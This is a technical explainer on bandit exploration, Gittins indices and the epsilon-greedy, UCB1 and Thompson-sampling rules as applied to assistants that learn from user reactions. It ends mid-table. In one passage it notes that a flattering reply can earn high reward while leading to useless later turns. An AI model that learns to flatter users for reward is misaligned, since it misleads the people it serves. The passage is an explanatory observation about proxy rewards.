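# Bandit exploration in systems that learn from their users, and how to limit the harm it does

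## What is a bandit problem, and how does an assistant pose one?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options whose rewards are uncertain, and observes the result of only the option it picks. The aim is to maximize the total reward over the whole series of choices. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out at different rates. Medical treatment motivated the first work on such problems, and websites now use the same methods to choose headlines, prices and advertisements. An AI assistant, a program that uses a large language model to answer requests in text, faces a version of the problem whenever people's reactions to its replies shape its later replies.

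Each option is an arm, and the number the learner records after a choice is the reward, such as 1 if the user accepts a suggestion and 0 if not. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) builds the basic model from K arms, T rounds and three assumptions. First, the learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Second, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, and every use of the arm draws from it independently. Third, the reward in any round lies between 0 and 1, so a single choice can lose at most 1.

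Exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best on present evidence, while exploration means choosing an arm partly to learn from the result. A learner that only exploits can get stuck on the first arm it tries if that arm does fairly well, and never try a better one. A learner that explores too much keeps using rounds on arms it already has good reason to think are poor.

The standard measure of how well a learner handles this conflict is regret, the total reward lost by comparison with always making the best choice. Write μ(a) for the average reward of arm a, μ_max for the highest such average, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the arms chosen in successive rounds. Then

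R(T) = μ_max · T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

If one reply style succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, each use of the second adds 0.1 to regret, so a thousand uses add 100 lost successes. A use of the second style that happens to succeed also adds 0.1, because regret is calculated from average success rates. Computing regret requires knowing the true averages, so researchers can use it to compare methods in theory or in simulation, but a running system can't calculate it.

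Regret suits a series of known length. For a series with no fixed end, the usual alternative is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward of 1 arriving t steps from now count as γᵗ. *Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of lecture notes by Goel and Yan (2017), uses two arms to show that the right choice can depend on γ. Arm A has had one success and two failures, and arm B has had 105 of each. If γ is 0, only the present reward counts, so B is the right choice, with an expected reward of 1/2 against 1/3 for A. If γ is extremely close to 1, the right choice is A, because three observations reveal very little about it and, if it turned out to be good, the benefit would last a very long time.

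Often the learner has some information before it chooses, such as the user's request and the conversation so far. This information is called the context, and a bandit problem that includes it is a contextual bandit. *OLIVIA* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, gives the usual definition: in each round the learner observes a context x, chooses an action a, and receives the reward of that action alone, and the best action is the one with the highest expected reward given x. There may then be no single arm that is best in every context, since code without commentary, for example, can suit an engineer but confuse a beginner. So the learner looks for a good policy, a rule that maps what it has observed to its next choice, and regret measures how much less reward it gets than the best policy would.

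### From medical treatments to coins

In *On the Likelihood That One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, William R. Thompson (1933) granted that arguments from a small number of observations are open to serious objection, but held that even meagre data may guide an action that cannot wait for more. In *On the Theory of Apportionment*, Thompson (1935) restated his rule for dividing individuals between two treatments. If the evidence so far gives a probability P that the first treatment is better, a share P of individuals should receive it, and the rest should receive the other.

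Under Thompson's rule, an individual gets the worse treatment with probability 2P(1 − P), which is 0.32 when P = 0.8. Giving everyone the favourite would lower this to 0.20, and an equal split would raise it to 0.50. Thompson's rule adds 0.12 to the favourite's figure because it keeps assigning some people the treatment that looks worse, in order to learn more about it. This difference shrinks towards zero as P approaches 1.

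Thompson tested the rule by shaking ball bearings in a cut-down cardboard box, so he didn't have to calculate P at every step. He compared a treatment that always failed with one that failed half the time. In four runs of 40 trials each, the treatment that always failed received 5, 9, 7 and 5 individuals, compared with 20 under an equal split. He also ran two tests of 100 trials each with failure rates of three quarters and one half, and the worse treatment received 23 and 14 individuals. The better treatment received more individuals in all six runs, but that is a very small number of runs.

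The mathematician Herbert Robbins gave the problem a more general form in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). He imagined two coins of unknown bias and a player who earns a dollar for every head. He judged a rule by the average loss per toss "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs", which is expected regret divided by the number of tosses. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it can lose 50 cents per toss, while one who switches coins only after a tail loses at most 17.2 cents per toss in the long run. Robbins showed that the loss per toss can fall to zero. His rule reserves certain tosses in advance for each coin, at ever wider intervals, and gives all the others to the coin with the better average so far. Exploration under this rule never stops, but its share of the tosses shrinks toward zero.

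The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its biographical memoir of Robbins, counts bandits among the research areas he created. But Thompson's papers are nearly two decades older, and Robbins's bibliography does not list them.

### Three levels of exploration in an assistant

An assistant can explore at the level of a single reply, a pair of replies, or the whole model. The same terms apply to all three, but the person who bears the consequences of a trial is in a different position in each case.

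| Level | Arm | Context | Reward | Person exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling different replies | A complete reply, or the style or prompt behind it | The request and the conversation so far | 1 if the user accepts the reply, 0 if not | The user who asked, who sees only that reply |
| Two replies side by side | Each of the two replies | The request and the conversation so far | The user's preference between them | The user who asked, who sees both |
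| Different model versions | A model version | Whatever the operator knows about the user beforehand, often nothing | A measure over the whole trial, such as the share of tasks completed | Every user in the group that gets the version, for as long as the trial runs |

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, drawing each from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce different replies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a review of methods that train models on people's judgments, describes two ways to treat this mathematically. Each piece of text can be a separate decision, or the entire reply can be one action with one reward, with the user's prompt as the context. The second description is a contextual bandit. It is simpler, but the feedback is sparse because a single number has to rate the whole reply. Random variation becomes exploration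 only when something records the outcome and later replies change because of it. This change doesn't require retraining. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) studies models that learn within the prompt from rewards for their earlier answers.

The number of possible replies is practically unlimited, so a learner that treated each one as its own arm would never try the same arm twice. Designers therefore tend to choose coarser arms. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) reviews more than 100 papers and finds bandit methods used in many parts of a language-model system, including to select prompts, decide whether to call an external tool, and choose which model should answer.

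When an assistant shows two replies and asks which is better, it poses a duelling bandit problem. The user's choice shows which reply they preferred, but not whether either was good. Seeing both replies gives the user some protection, but only to the extent that they can tell which is better. Someone who asks about a drug interaction, for example, may well prefer the more confident answer even if it is wrong.

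When the options are model versions, users see no alternative to the one they are assigned. One assignment can also produce hundreds of exposures, where an exposure is one occasion on which a real user receives an option under trial. If the new version has a fault that appears only in long conversations, the same users encounter it repeatedly until the operator notices.

### Adaptive allocation and the fixed test

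Operators commonly compare two versions with an A/B test, which assigns users to them at random. In the simplest kind, the operator fixes each version's share of users and the total number of users beforehand, waits until the test ends, and then gives everyone the version that did better. Adaptive allocation changes the shares as results come in. Suppose a test splits 20,000 users equally between a version that succeeds 60% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time. The test would produce 1,000 fewer successes than giving everyone the better version. The difference would normally be clear after the first 2,000 users, when the shortfall was only 100, and an adaptive method would by then be moving people away from the worse version.

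Slivkins analyses the fixed design under the name "explore-first", which tries each arm N times and then uses the one with the higher average for the rest of the T rounds. With high probability, each measured average lies within √(2 log T / N) of the arm's true average, so if the test picks the worse of two arms, their true averages must be close. Regret is then at most about N from the test, plus a term of order T·√(log T / N) from the later rounds. A longer test raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is lowest when N is near T^(2/3), and regret then grows at about that rate. Methods that respond to results as they arrive reduce the rate to about √T. Over a million conversations, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret bound is 10,000 for explore-first and 1,000 for these methods. Both figures are guarantees for unfavourable cases, not forecasts for a particular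 product.

The fixed test's advantage is that its result is easier to interpret. Robbins pointed out that if an experimenter keeps sampling until a standard test shows a significant difference, the test is certain to show one eventually, even where none exists. Fixing the sample size in advance prevents this. An adaptive method constantly uses incoming data to decide what to try next, so how often it uses an arm depends on that arm's earlier results. It might, for instance, try an arm a third time only if the first two tries failed. The ordinary formulas for a fixed sample do not account for this, so adaptive methods need different ones.

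### Where the mapping is loose

The basic bandit problem covers only one turn of a conversation. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* explicitly limits itself to single-step episodes. *OLIVIA* deals with agents that take many steps, and includes the growing history in the context for each new choice so that the learner can take account of what has already happened. But the bandit formulation still has no term for how a choice affects later turns. A reply that flatters the user may earn a good reward now and lead to ten useless turns, and the learner will still credit the flattery with the good reward.

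Users change as well. Slivkins observes that real applications are stable only for limited periods, so a system has to give old data less weight and collect enough new data within each period. An assistant therefore has to keep exploring and keep accepting the losses that exploration brings. A style that failed in spring may be worth trying again in autumn, because different people have arrived or the old users have learned to ask differently.

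A reward signal can be delayed, partial or noisy, according to Chen and colleagues, and an assistant may have to deal with all three. Slivkins explains that on websites the click often arrives long after the choice, so the system logs the choice and the outcome separately and joins the records later, and some rewards get lost or attached to the wrong choice. The problem is often worse for an assistant. If a user copies a piece of code and it breaks a week later, the system will probably never record the failure. Most users may give no rating, and either counting silence as failure or leaving silent users out builds a guess about them into the reward. Even a complete record holds only what Slivkins calls a proxy for the long-term objective. For example, a user's acceptance of a reply is sometimes poor evidence that it helped.

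### A worked example

A simple example leaves out these complications so that the calculations are easier to follow. An assistant has an established reply style that succeeds 60% of the time. Always using it is the baseline policy, the established policy whose performance the operator knows and treats as acceptable. The assistant also has a new style that either always succeeds, with probability 0.3, or always fails, with probability 0.7, so one use reveals which. A success has reward 1 and a failure has reward 0.

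The 0.3 describes the operator's uncertainty about the new style. If the style were instead known to succeed in three conversations out of ten, its expected reward on first use would still be 0.3, but the operator would have no reason to try it, because its success rate would stay below 0.6. The new style is worth considering only because a single trial could show that it is perfect, and every later conversation would then gain 0.4.

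Over 1,000 conversations, a learner that never tries the new style has a regret of 400 if the style is good and zero if it is bad. A learner that tries it once, in the first conversation, and then keeps whichever style is better has a regret of zero if the new style is good and 0.6 if it is bad. Weighted by the probabilities, the expected regret is 120 lost successes without the trial and 0.42 with it. But the trial raises the first person's chance of a failed reply from 40% to 70%, and the benefit goes to whoever comes later. The Gittins index can be used to calculate exactly how much those later conversations must count before the trial is worthwhile.

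## How does the Gittins index decide when to explore?

The Gittins index is a single number that combines the reward an arm is likely to give now with the value of learning more about that arm. The learner calculates each arm's index separately, plays the arm with the highest index, and updates that arm's index when the result comes in. Gittins and Jones presented the method at a statisticians' meeting in Budapest in 1972. In *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber retells a story in which a scholar answers that the bandit problem is "not of such a nature that it can be solved" when a colleague asks what he would say if someone had solved it.

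Solving a bandit problem for all the arms together quickly becomes impractical. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014) point out in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation* that if each of n arms can be in m different states, the learner faces mⁿ combinations. Ten arms with 100 states each have 10²⁰. The Gittins index lets the learner solve ten separate problems of 100 states instead.

### The index as a ratio and as a sure payment

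An arm's state is everything the learner knows that bears on the arm's future rewards. For a reply style, it might be the number of successes and failures so far. Playing the arm gives a reward and moves the arm to a new state, with probabilities that the learner can calculate. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from successive plays, the index of an arm in state x is

G(x) = the largest possible value of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1)·r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)].

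Here E means the expected value given the present state, and τ is the number of plays before the learner stops, which must be at least 1. The numerator is expected discounted reward and the denominator is expected discounted time, so the index is a rate of reward per unit of time. The learner picks the stopping rule that maximizes this rate. A stopping rule can use only what the learner has already seen, so "stop after the first failure" is allowed but "stop just before the first failure" is not. Stopping after one play gives the arm's present expected reward, so the index can't be lower than that. It is higher when the learner can gain by continuing after good results and leaving after bad ones.

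A more intuitive way to understand the index is to suppose that the only alternative to the arm is a sure payment of λ per step. The learner should play the arm if λ is very low and take the payment if λ is very high. The index is the value of λ at which the two are equally good.

*Gittins Index Theorem and Multi-Armed Bandits* (He, 2024) derives the ratio from this reading. Once the learner has good reason to switch to the payment, it never has reason to switch back, because taking the payment reveals nothing new about the arm. Taking the payment forever is worth λ/(1 − γ). Playing the arm τ times and then switching is worth the expected discounted rewards from those plays plus E[γ^τ]·λ/(1 − γ). Setting the two values equal and solving for λ gives the ratio above, since (1 − γ^τ)/(1 − γ) equals 1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1).

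### The new reply style

The established style in the earlier example works like a guaranteed reward of 0.6 per conversation, so its index is 0.6 for any γ.

Because one use of the new style settles whether it is perfect or useless, the best stopping rule is to drop it after a failure and keep it forever after a success. With a 0.3 chance that it is perfect, its expected discounted reward is 0.3/(1 − γ), and its expected discounted time is 0.7 + 0.3/(1 − γ), because with probability 0.7 the trial lasts only one step. So its index is

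G = (0.3/(1 − γ)) / (0.7 + 0.3/(1 − γ)).

At γ = 0.5, the new style's index is 0.46, below the old style's 0.6, so an impatient operator never tries the new style. At γ = 0.9, the new style's index rises to 0.81, so a patient operator tries it at once. Adding up the rewards directly leads to the same decisions. With γ = 0.9, the expected total discounted reward is 6 for staying with the old style and 6.78 for trying the new one first. With γ = 0.5, the totals are 1.2 and 1.02.

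The two indices are equal when γ is about 0.71, which makes the weights on all the conversations, including the first, add up to 3.5. The trial is worthwhile if the weights add up to more than that.

Large products have far more conversations than that. If the weights add up to a million, a style with only a two-in-a-million chance of being perfect has an index above 0.6. With so many later users to benefit, the calculation supports trying almost any style that might turn out to be excellent. It assigns a failed reply a reward of zero, never a negative one.

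### The theorem and its conditions

Gittins proved that a learner maximizes expected total discounted reward by always playing the arm with the highest index. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) prove the slightly stronger result that a policy is optimal if and only if it always plays an arm with the highest index.

The theorem assumes that the learner plays one arm at a time and has only one way to play it. The arms must be independent, so a result from one carries no information about another, and an arm must stay unchanged when the learner doesn't play it. The reward must depend only on the state of the arm in use, not on the other arms or on what the learner played before. The discount factor must be constant and below 1, and rewards must be bounded. Scully and Terenin also allow a version without discounting, if the process is certain to end and its total reward has a finite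 expected size.

Chakravorty and Mahajan, following Gittins, explain that these conditions make the problem much easier than most planning problems because no decision is irrevocable. An arm that the learner passes over will still be there, unchanged, at the next step.

### Weber's proof

Weber's proof replaces the sure payment with a charge. A gambler keeps the rewards from an arm but must pay the charge for every play. The fair charge is the highest one at which the gambler would play at least once more, if free to stop at any time after that. It equals the Gittins index because it makes the best possible expected profit zero.

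*Gittins' Index Theorem* (Singla, 2022) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. An arm pays 1, then 10, then 1, then 1, and then nothing. The fair charge at the start is 4 per play, because a gambler who pays it loses 3 on the first play and gains 6 on the second, which discounting reduces to 3. Suppose the learner can also take a sure payment of 3 per step. Taking the sure payment from the start is worth 6 in total, while playing the arm twice and then switching to the sure payment is worth 7.5. A learner who looked only at the next reward would take the sure payment immediately, because the arm's first reward is only 1.

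Now suppose the casino starts the fee at the fair charge and adjusts it as play goes on. If the arm's index falls below the fee, the gambler would want to quit, so the casino lowers the fee to the new index. Otherwise, it leaves the fee alone. Weber calls this fee the prevailing charge. It equals the lowest index the arm has had so far, so it never goes up. For Singla's arm, the indices are 4, 10, 1, 1 and 0, and the prevailing charges are 4, 4, 1, 1 and 0.

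The gambler can't expect to profit under these fees. Each time the casino sets a fee on an arm, it chooses the level at which the gambler can at best expect to break even on that arm. Moving between arms doesn't help, because none of them offers an expected profit above zero. So under any policy, the gambler's expected discounted reward is at most the expected discounted fees.

The next step is to find the policy under which the learner pays the most in fees. If what each arm will do on its first play, its second play and so on is fixed in advance, each arm has a fixed list of fees, and the learner controls only how to merge the lists. Because later payments count for less, the total is greatest when the largest fees come first. In Weber's example, one arm has fees of 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and another has 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. The best order is 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2. Paying a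 10 immediately before the 20 instead of immediately after it would reduce the total by 10(1 − γ). Since the fees in each list never rise, always playing the arm with the highest fee produces the best order.

The last step is to show that the highest-index policy breaks even exactly. A gambler falls short of breaking even by leaving an arm while its index is above its fee. Someone who left Singla's arm after one play, for example, would have paid 4 for a reward of 1 and given up the 10. The highest-index policy doesn't do this, because it stays with an arm whose index rises and leaves only after the index has fallen to a new low.

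The highest-index policy therefore earns exactly what it pays in fees, and no policy can pay more. Every other policy earns at most what it pays, so none can earn more than the highest-index policy.

### An arm with an unknown success rate

Few real reply styles either always succeed or always fail. Suppose instead that the operator regards every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After s successes and f failures, the expected success rate is (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Weber gives these values of the index for γ = 0.9:

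| Failures so far | 0 successes | 1 success | 2 successes | 3 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7029 | 0.8001 | 0.8452 | 0.8723 |
| 1 | 0.5001 | 0.6346 | 0.7072 | 0.7539 |
| 2 | 0.3796 | 0.5163 | 0.6010 | 0.6579 |
| 3 | 0.3021 | 0.4342 | 0.5184 | 0.5809 |

An untried style has an expected success rate of 0.5, but its index is 0.7029, so the operator tries it over an established style with a success rate of 0.6. If the first trial fails, the index drops to 0.5001 and the operator goes back to the established style for good. After one success and one failure, the index is 0.6346 and the trial continues. After two of each, the index is barely above 0.6 and the trial still continues, but after three of each it is below 0.6 and the trial ends. The expected success rate is 0.5 whenever successes and failures are equal, but the index falls towards 0.5 as evidence accumulates because there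 is less left to learn.

The same effect can rank an arm above one with a higher expected success rate. An arm with one success and two failures has an expected success rate of 0.40 and an index of 0.5163. An arm with five successes and six failures has an expected success rate of 0.46 and an index of 0.5156. The policy chooses the less tested arm because its index is slightly higher.

The index policy can also give up on the best arm. A new style that would succeed 90% of the time still has a one-in-ten chance of failing on its first reply, and the operator then never uses it again. Chakravorty and Mahajan cite several proofs that, in general, the policy eventually settles on one arm forever and has a positive probability of settling on the wrong one. Expected regret then grows in proportion to the number of conversations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because discounting makes very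 late losses count for almost nothing. But the index policy with γ = 0.9 is not optimal for an operator who cares equally about the thousandth user and the first.

Raising γ never lowers the index. Chakravorty and Mahajan report that as γ approaches 1, the policy comes to resemble playing the arm with the fewest failures and breaking ties in favour of the arm with the most successes. If γ is close enough to 1, an arm with 1,000 more successes and one more failure than another has the lower index. An extremely patient learner will therefore leave a good arm after a single failure and try one that has not failed yet.

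### How to compute it

When an arm has a finite number of states, the learner can find the indices in order from the highest down. Chakravorty and Mahajan illustrate this with an arm whose four states give rewards of 16, 19, 30 and 4, with γ = 0.75. State 3 has the highest reward, so its index is 30. From state 1 there is an 80% chance of moving to state 3, and the learner would continue only if that happened. This gives a ratio of (16 + 0.75 × 0.8 × 30)/(1 + 0.75 × 0.8), which is 21.25. The same calculation gives 19.77 for state 2 and 4 for state 4. State 1 therefore has the second-highest index, although state 2 gives a larger immediate reward. The learner then repeats the calculation for the remaining states, continuing whenever the arm is in state 1 or state 3. The final indices are 20.37 for state 2 and 13.24 for state 4.

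An arm with an unknown success rate has infinitely many states, because the counts of successes and failures can grow without limit. The usual solution is to ignore states with more than some large number of observations. Write a for the number of successes plus 1 and b for the number of failures plus 1, so that a uniform prior starts at a = b = 1. For a given sure payment λ, the value V of having both the arm and the payment available satisfies

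V(a, b) = max{ λ/(1 − γ), p·[1 + γV(a + 1, b)] + (1 − p)·γV(a, b + 1) }, where p = a/(a + b).

The first option is to take the payment forever, and the second is to play once and then choose again. A computer solves this choice for different values of λ until it finds the one at which the two options are equal in value. Cutting off the large counts barely changes the result, because discounting gives distant rewards very little weight. At γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has a weight below 0.00003. Gittins published tables, accurate to four decimal places, for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.99.

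An operator can compute the indices in advance, so the running system only has to look them up. Small errors in the indices are tolerable because they reduce the total reward only slightly below the best possible. The calculation becomes much harder when an arm's state consists of many continuous quantities, and Scully and Terenin list finding an efficient general method for such arms as an open problem.

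### When the highest index is not the best choice

Suppose that changing style confuses users, and each change reduces the reward by 0.6. In the example with γ = 0.9, trying the new style was worth 0.78 more than staying with the old one. An operator who already uses the old style would lose 0.6 by switching and, with probability 0.7, another 0.6 one step later by switching back. The expected discounted loss is 0.98, which exceeds the 0.78 gain, so this operator should keep the old style. But an operator with no style yet in use would lose only from the possible switch back, an expected 0.38, and should still try the new style. The new style is in the same state in both cases, so no index that depends on its state alone can lead to the right choice in both.

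Correlated arms cause a different problem, because trying one arm can give useful information about the others. Suppose there are ten new styles, of which one always succeeds and nine always fail. An eleventh arm pays 0.01 if the first style is the good one, 0.02 if the second is, and so on up to 0.10. With γ = 0.9, each new style has an index of 0.53 and the eleventh arm has an index of at most 0.10. The index policy therefore stays with the established style, which pays an average of 0.6 per play, and earns an expected discounted total of 6. Playing the eleventh arm once would identify the perfect style and raise that total to about 9.06. The example is artificial, but reply styles often share wording or tone, so one style's failure is evidence about similar styles.

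The proof also fails when arms change while nobody plays them, because their fees no longer form a fixed list that the learner can merge in any order. Scully and Terenin call these problems restless bandits. An assistant faces one when its users' habits change, or when it receives a new request that changes what every arm is worth. Peter Whittle extended the index to restless arms, but his version gives a good policy only under certain conditions. Discounting doesn't break the proof, because it reduces the value of every arm's future rewards by the same factor at each step.

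A fixed end date causes a related problem. As the end approaches, the learner has less time to use what it discovers, so the index of an unplayed arm falls even though its state is the same. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives an example with two rounds and no discounting. The learner's estimate of the average reward is 0 for arm 1, with a variance of 1, and 0.1 for arm 2, with a variance of 1/2. The indices are 0.195 for arm 1 and 0.213 for arm 2, so the index policy plays arm 2 first. Its expected total is about 0.318, while starting with arm 1 would give 0.335. The loss is small, but it shows that the theorem doesn't hold with a fixed end date. According to Lattimore, the index policy is optimal in general only when each step of delay multiplies rewards by the same factor.

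### Using the index without the theorem

Scully and Terenin argue that the Gittins index is still useful when it isn't optimal. Their main idea is to compare each uncertain option with the sure option that would be equally attractive, which remains sensible even then.

A problem called Pandora's box illustrates how the index works. A searcher pays to open boxes and can keep one prize at the end. The searcher already has a prize of 10 and can open two more boxes for 1 each. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. A searcher planning only one step ahead would open box 1, since its expected gain after the fee is 1, compared with 0.6 for box 2. A box's index is the value of the prize in hand at which opening the box would only just be worth the fee. This is 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2. Opening box 2 first leaves box 1 available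 if box 2 is empty, and gives an expected final value of 11.4 after fees, compared with 11.3 for opening box 1 first.

Their evidence for harder problems comes partly from Bayesian optimization, the search for the best setting of an expensive process such as training a machine-learning model. Nearby settings tend to give similar results, so the options are correlated and the theorem doesn't apply. Xie and colleagues tested the index policy and a close variant on three benchmark problems, with 16 runs of each. The two policies did best on two problems and were competitive on the third. This version of the index policy updates every option after each result, but it doesn't account for how much a future trial will reveal about other options, so it would still miss the eleventh arm in the example above.

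The index also runs into difficulty when an arm can be used in more than one way. For example, an operator might pay people to test a new reply style before release, or release it without testing. Scully and Terenin discuss a version of Pandora's box like this, in which the searcher may take a box without opening it. Finding the optimal policy is then NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case, and the index policy is no longer always optimal, though the known methods for finding a nearly optimal solution use it. None of this evidence comes from trials on people, so it supports testing the index in simulation more than relying on it in a live assistant.

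For series with a fixed end, Lattimore proved a guarantee about regret. He studied d arms over n rounds, with rewards that follow a normal distribution, and a learner that starts with no preference between the arms. If Δᵢ is the difference between the average reward of the best arm and that of arm i, expected regret is at most

c · Σ (log n/Δᵢ + Δᵢ),

where the sum covers every arm worse than the best and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the problem. Regret therefore grows only with the logarithm of n. No rule that performs reasonably well on every such problem can do better than this in the long run, apart from the size of the constant. The discounted policy has no such guarantee, since it can settle permanently on the wrong arm.

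Lattimore also shows how exploration should decline as the end approaches. The index is the arm's expected reward plus a bonus. With 10,000 rounds left, his upper limit on the bonus is 3.4 standard deviations of the learner's uncertainty about the arm's average reward. With ten rounds left the limit is 1.45 standard deviations, and in the last round the bonus is zero.

In Lattimore's simulations, the index policy was never much worse than the best existing rules with regret guarantees, and it was often much better. But his results depend on the starting beliefs. A learner that begins with a mistaken preference for one arm will recover eventually, but may lose a lot first. Computing the exact index is practical for up to about 10,000 rounds, far fewer than the number of conversations a popular assistant has in a day. For longer series, Lattimore proposes an approximate index that needs only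 an arm's average reward, the number of times the learner has played it and the number of rounds left.

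## Which simpler rules do working systems use?

The exact Gittins index takes too long to compute for a product with millions of conversations, and with a fixed discount factor the index policy can settle permanently on the wrong arm. The usual simpler rules are epsilon-greedy, UCB1 and Thompson sampling, which take less computation and need little more than a count of each arm's successes and failures.

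Suppose an assistant has had ten conversations and used one of three reply styles in each. The table shows the results so far and how each rule would treat the styles in the eleventh.

| Style | Successes | Failures | Average | Epsilon-greedy: chance of use | UCB1: score | Thompson sampling: chance of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 93.3% | 1.56 | 57.3% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.3% | 2.02 | 39.2% |
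| C | 0 | 3 | 0.00 | 3.3% | 1.24 | 3.5% |

### Epsilon-greedy

Under epsilon-greedy, the learner picks the arm with the highest average with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks an arm at random. The table assumes ε = 0.1. Style A has the best average, so it gets 90% of the choices plus a third of the remaining 10%. Styles B and C each get a third of that 10% too, although C has failed every time and B has hardly been tried.

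If ε stays constant, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With two styles that succeed 60% and 50% of the time, the system would use the worse one 50,000 times in a million conversations through random choices alone. That would mean 5,000 fewer successes, even if the system had correctly identified the better style from the start.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that regret grows only logarithmically if ε shrinks at the right speed. With K arms, they set ε in round n to cK/(d²n), capped at 1, where c is a constant the operator chooses and d is no larger than the gap between the best arm and the next best. With two styles, d = 0.1 and c = 6, the style is chosen at random in each of the first 1,200 conversations, and over a million conversations random choices use the worse style about 4,600 times.

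However, the operator has to know something about the gap in advance. Auer and colleagues simulated seven problems with two or ten arms for 100,000 rounds each, averaging the results over 100 runs. Shrinking epsilon-greedy was almost always the best rule when they tuned c for each problem, but it usually got worse quickly when c was wrong. It also did less well when there were several inferior arms of differing quality, because it explores them all equally.

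### UCB1

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. The learner uses each arm once, and after that always chooses the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln n / nₐ),

where n is the number of choices so far and nₐ is the number of times the learner has used arm a. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner uses the arm and grows slowly while the learner neglects it. For rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that an arm's true average lies above its score is at most 1/n⁴ for a given number of uses, or one in 10,000 when n = 10.

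Style B has the highest score in the table, at 0.5 + √(2 ln 10 / 2) = 2.02, so the learner uses it. If B failed in the next two conversations, the learner would return to A. All three scores are above 1, the highest possible success rate, so at this stage the bonus matters more than the averages.

The proof of the regret guarantee is short. Suppose the learner chooses an inferior arm whose true average is Δ below the best. Then at least one of three things must be true: the best arm's results have been unusually bad, the inferior arm's results have been unusually good, or the inferior arm's bonus is still more than Δ/2. The unusual results are so rare that they add only a small constant to the expected number of uses. The bonus falls to Δ/2 once the learner has used the arm 8 ln n / Δ² times. The expected number of uses is therefore at most

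8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 and a million rounds, this limit is about 11,060 uses, or 1,106 lost successes. It holds even when the gap isn't known in advance. In practice, UCB1 explores more than necessary. Auer and colleagues got much better results from a variant that gives a smaller bonus to arms with less variable rewards, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

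### Thompson sampling

Thompson's rule matches each arm's share of use to its probability of being the best. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) explains that a computer can follow this rule without calculating that probability. For an arm with s successes and f failures, the learner draws a random number from the beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. This distribution describes which success rates are plausible after those results, if every rate was equally likely at first. The learner draws one number per arm and uses the arm with the highest number.

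In the eleventh conversation, the draws might be 0.55 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.12 for C, so the learner would use B. Over many repetitions of the same round, it would use A 57.3% of the time, B 39.2% and C 3.5%. B gets a large share because it has only two results and could well be better than A. Unlike epsilon-greedy, the rule selects C much less often than B.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns against the common mistake of drawing a simulated success or failure instead of a success rate. Two arms with the same expected success rate would then look identical, even if the learner had used one a thousand times and had never used the other.

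Thompson sampling also handles late results better because its choices are random. Suppose the next 1,000 conversations begin before any new result arrives. A UCB1 learner that doesn't update its counts would give style B to all 1,000 people, while Thompson sampling would give B to about 392 of them. Agrawal and Goyal cite experiments on advertising and news recommendation in which Thompson sampling matched or beat UCB methods and was less sensitive to delay.

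They also prove that its regret over T rounds with K arms is at most of order √(KT ln T), however close the arms' average rewards are. UCB1 has a guarantee of the same order, and no rule can improve on this worst-case bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

### How many people must get the worse reply

In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved a lower limit on how often a good learner must use an inferior arm. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) states it as a count for each such arm. The theorem covers consistent policies, which are policies that learn well on every problem in a given class. More exactly, whatever the true success rates are, the policy's regret must eventually grow more slowly than any positive power of T. If an arm has success rate p and the best arm has rate q, a consistent policy must in the long run use the inferior arm about

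ln T / kl(p, q) times or more on average, where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The relative entropy kl(p, q) measures how much evidence one use of the arm gives, on average, that its success rate is p rather than q. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, it is 0.0204. With a million rounds, ln T is 13.8, and dividing that by 0.0204 gives about 677 uses of the worse style.

The formula comes from comparing the real world with a second one in which the style that succeeds 50% of the time succeeds slightly more than 60% of the time. A good learner in the second world has to use this style almost always. The learner can tell which world it is in only from the results of using that style. After N uses, the probability of still seeing results typical of a 50% style in the second world is roughly e^(−0.0204N). If the learner then gave up on the style, it would choose wrongly for most of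 the million rounds. To keep the expected number of such mistakes near one, the probability must be about one in a million, which requires N to be about 677.

For users, this means 677 conversations with the worse style and about 68 extra failures. An operator can avoid this by never trying the style, but would then lose an average of one success in every ten conversations if it turned out to be ten points better. Stopping the trials permanently after a fixed number doesn't avoid the limit either, because it leaves a fixed chance of having dropped the better style. If the trials continue, the exposures become rarer but never end, and going from one million rounds to ten million adds about 113.

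The number depends heavily on how far apart the arms are:

| Success rate of the worse style (the best is 0.6) | Uses in a million rounds | Lost successes |
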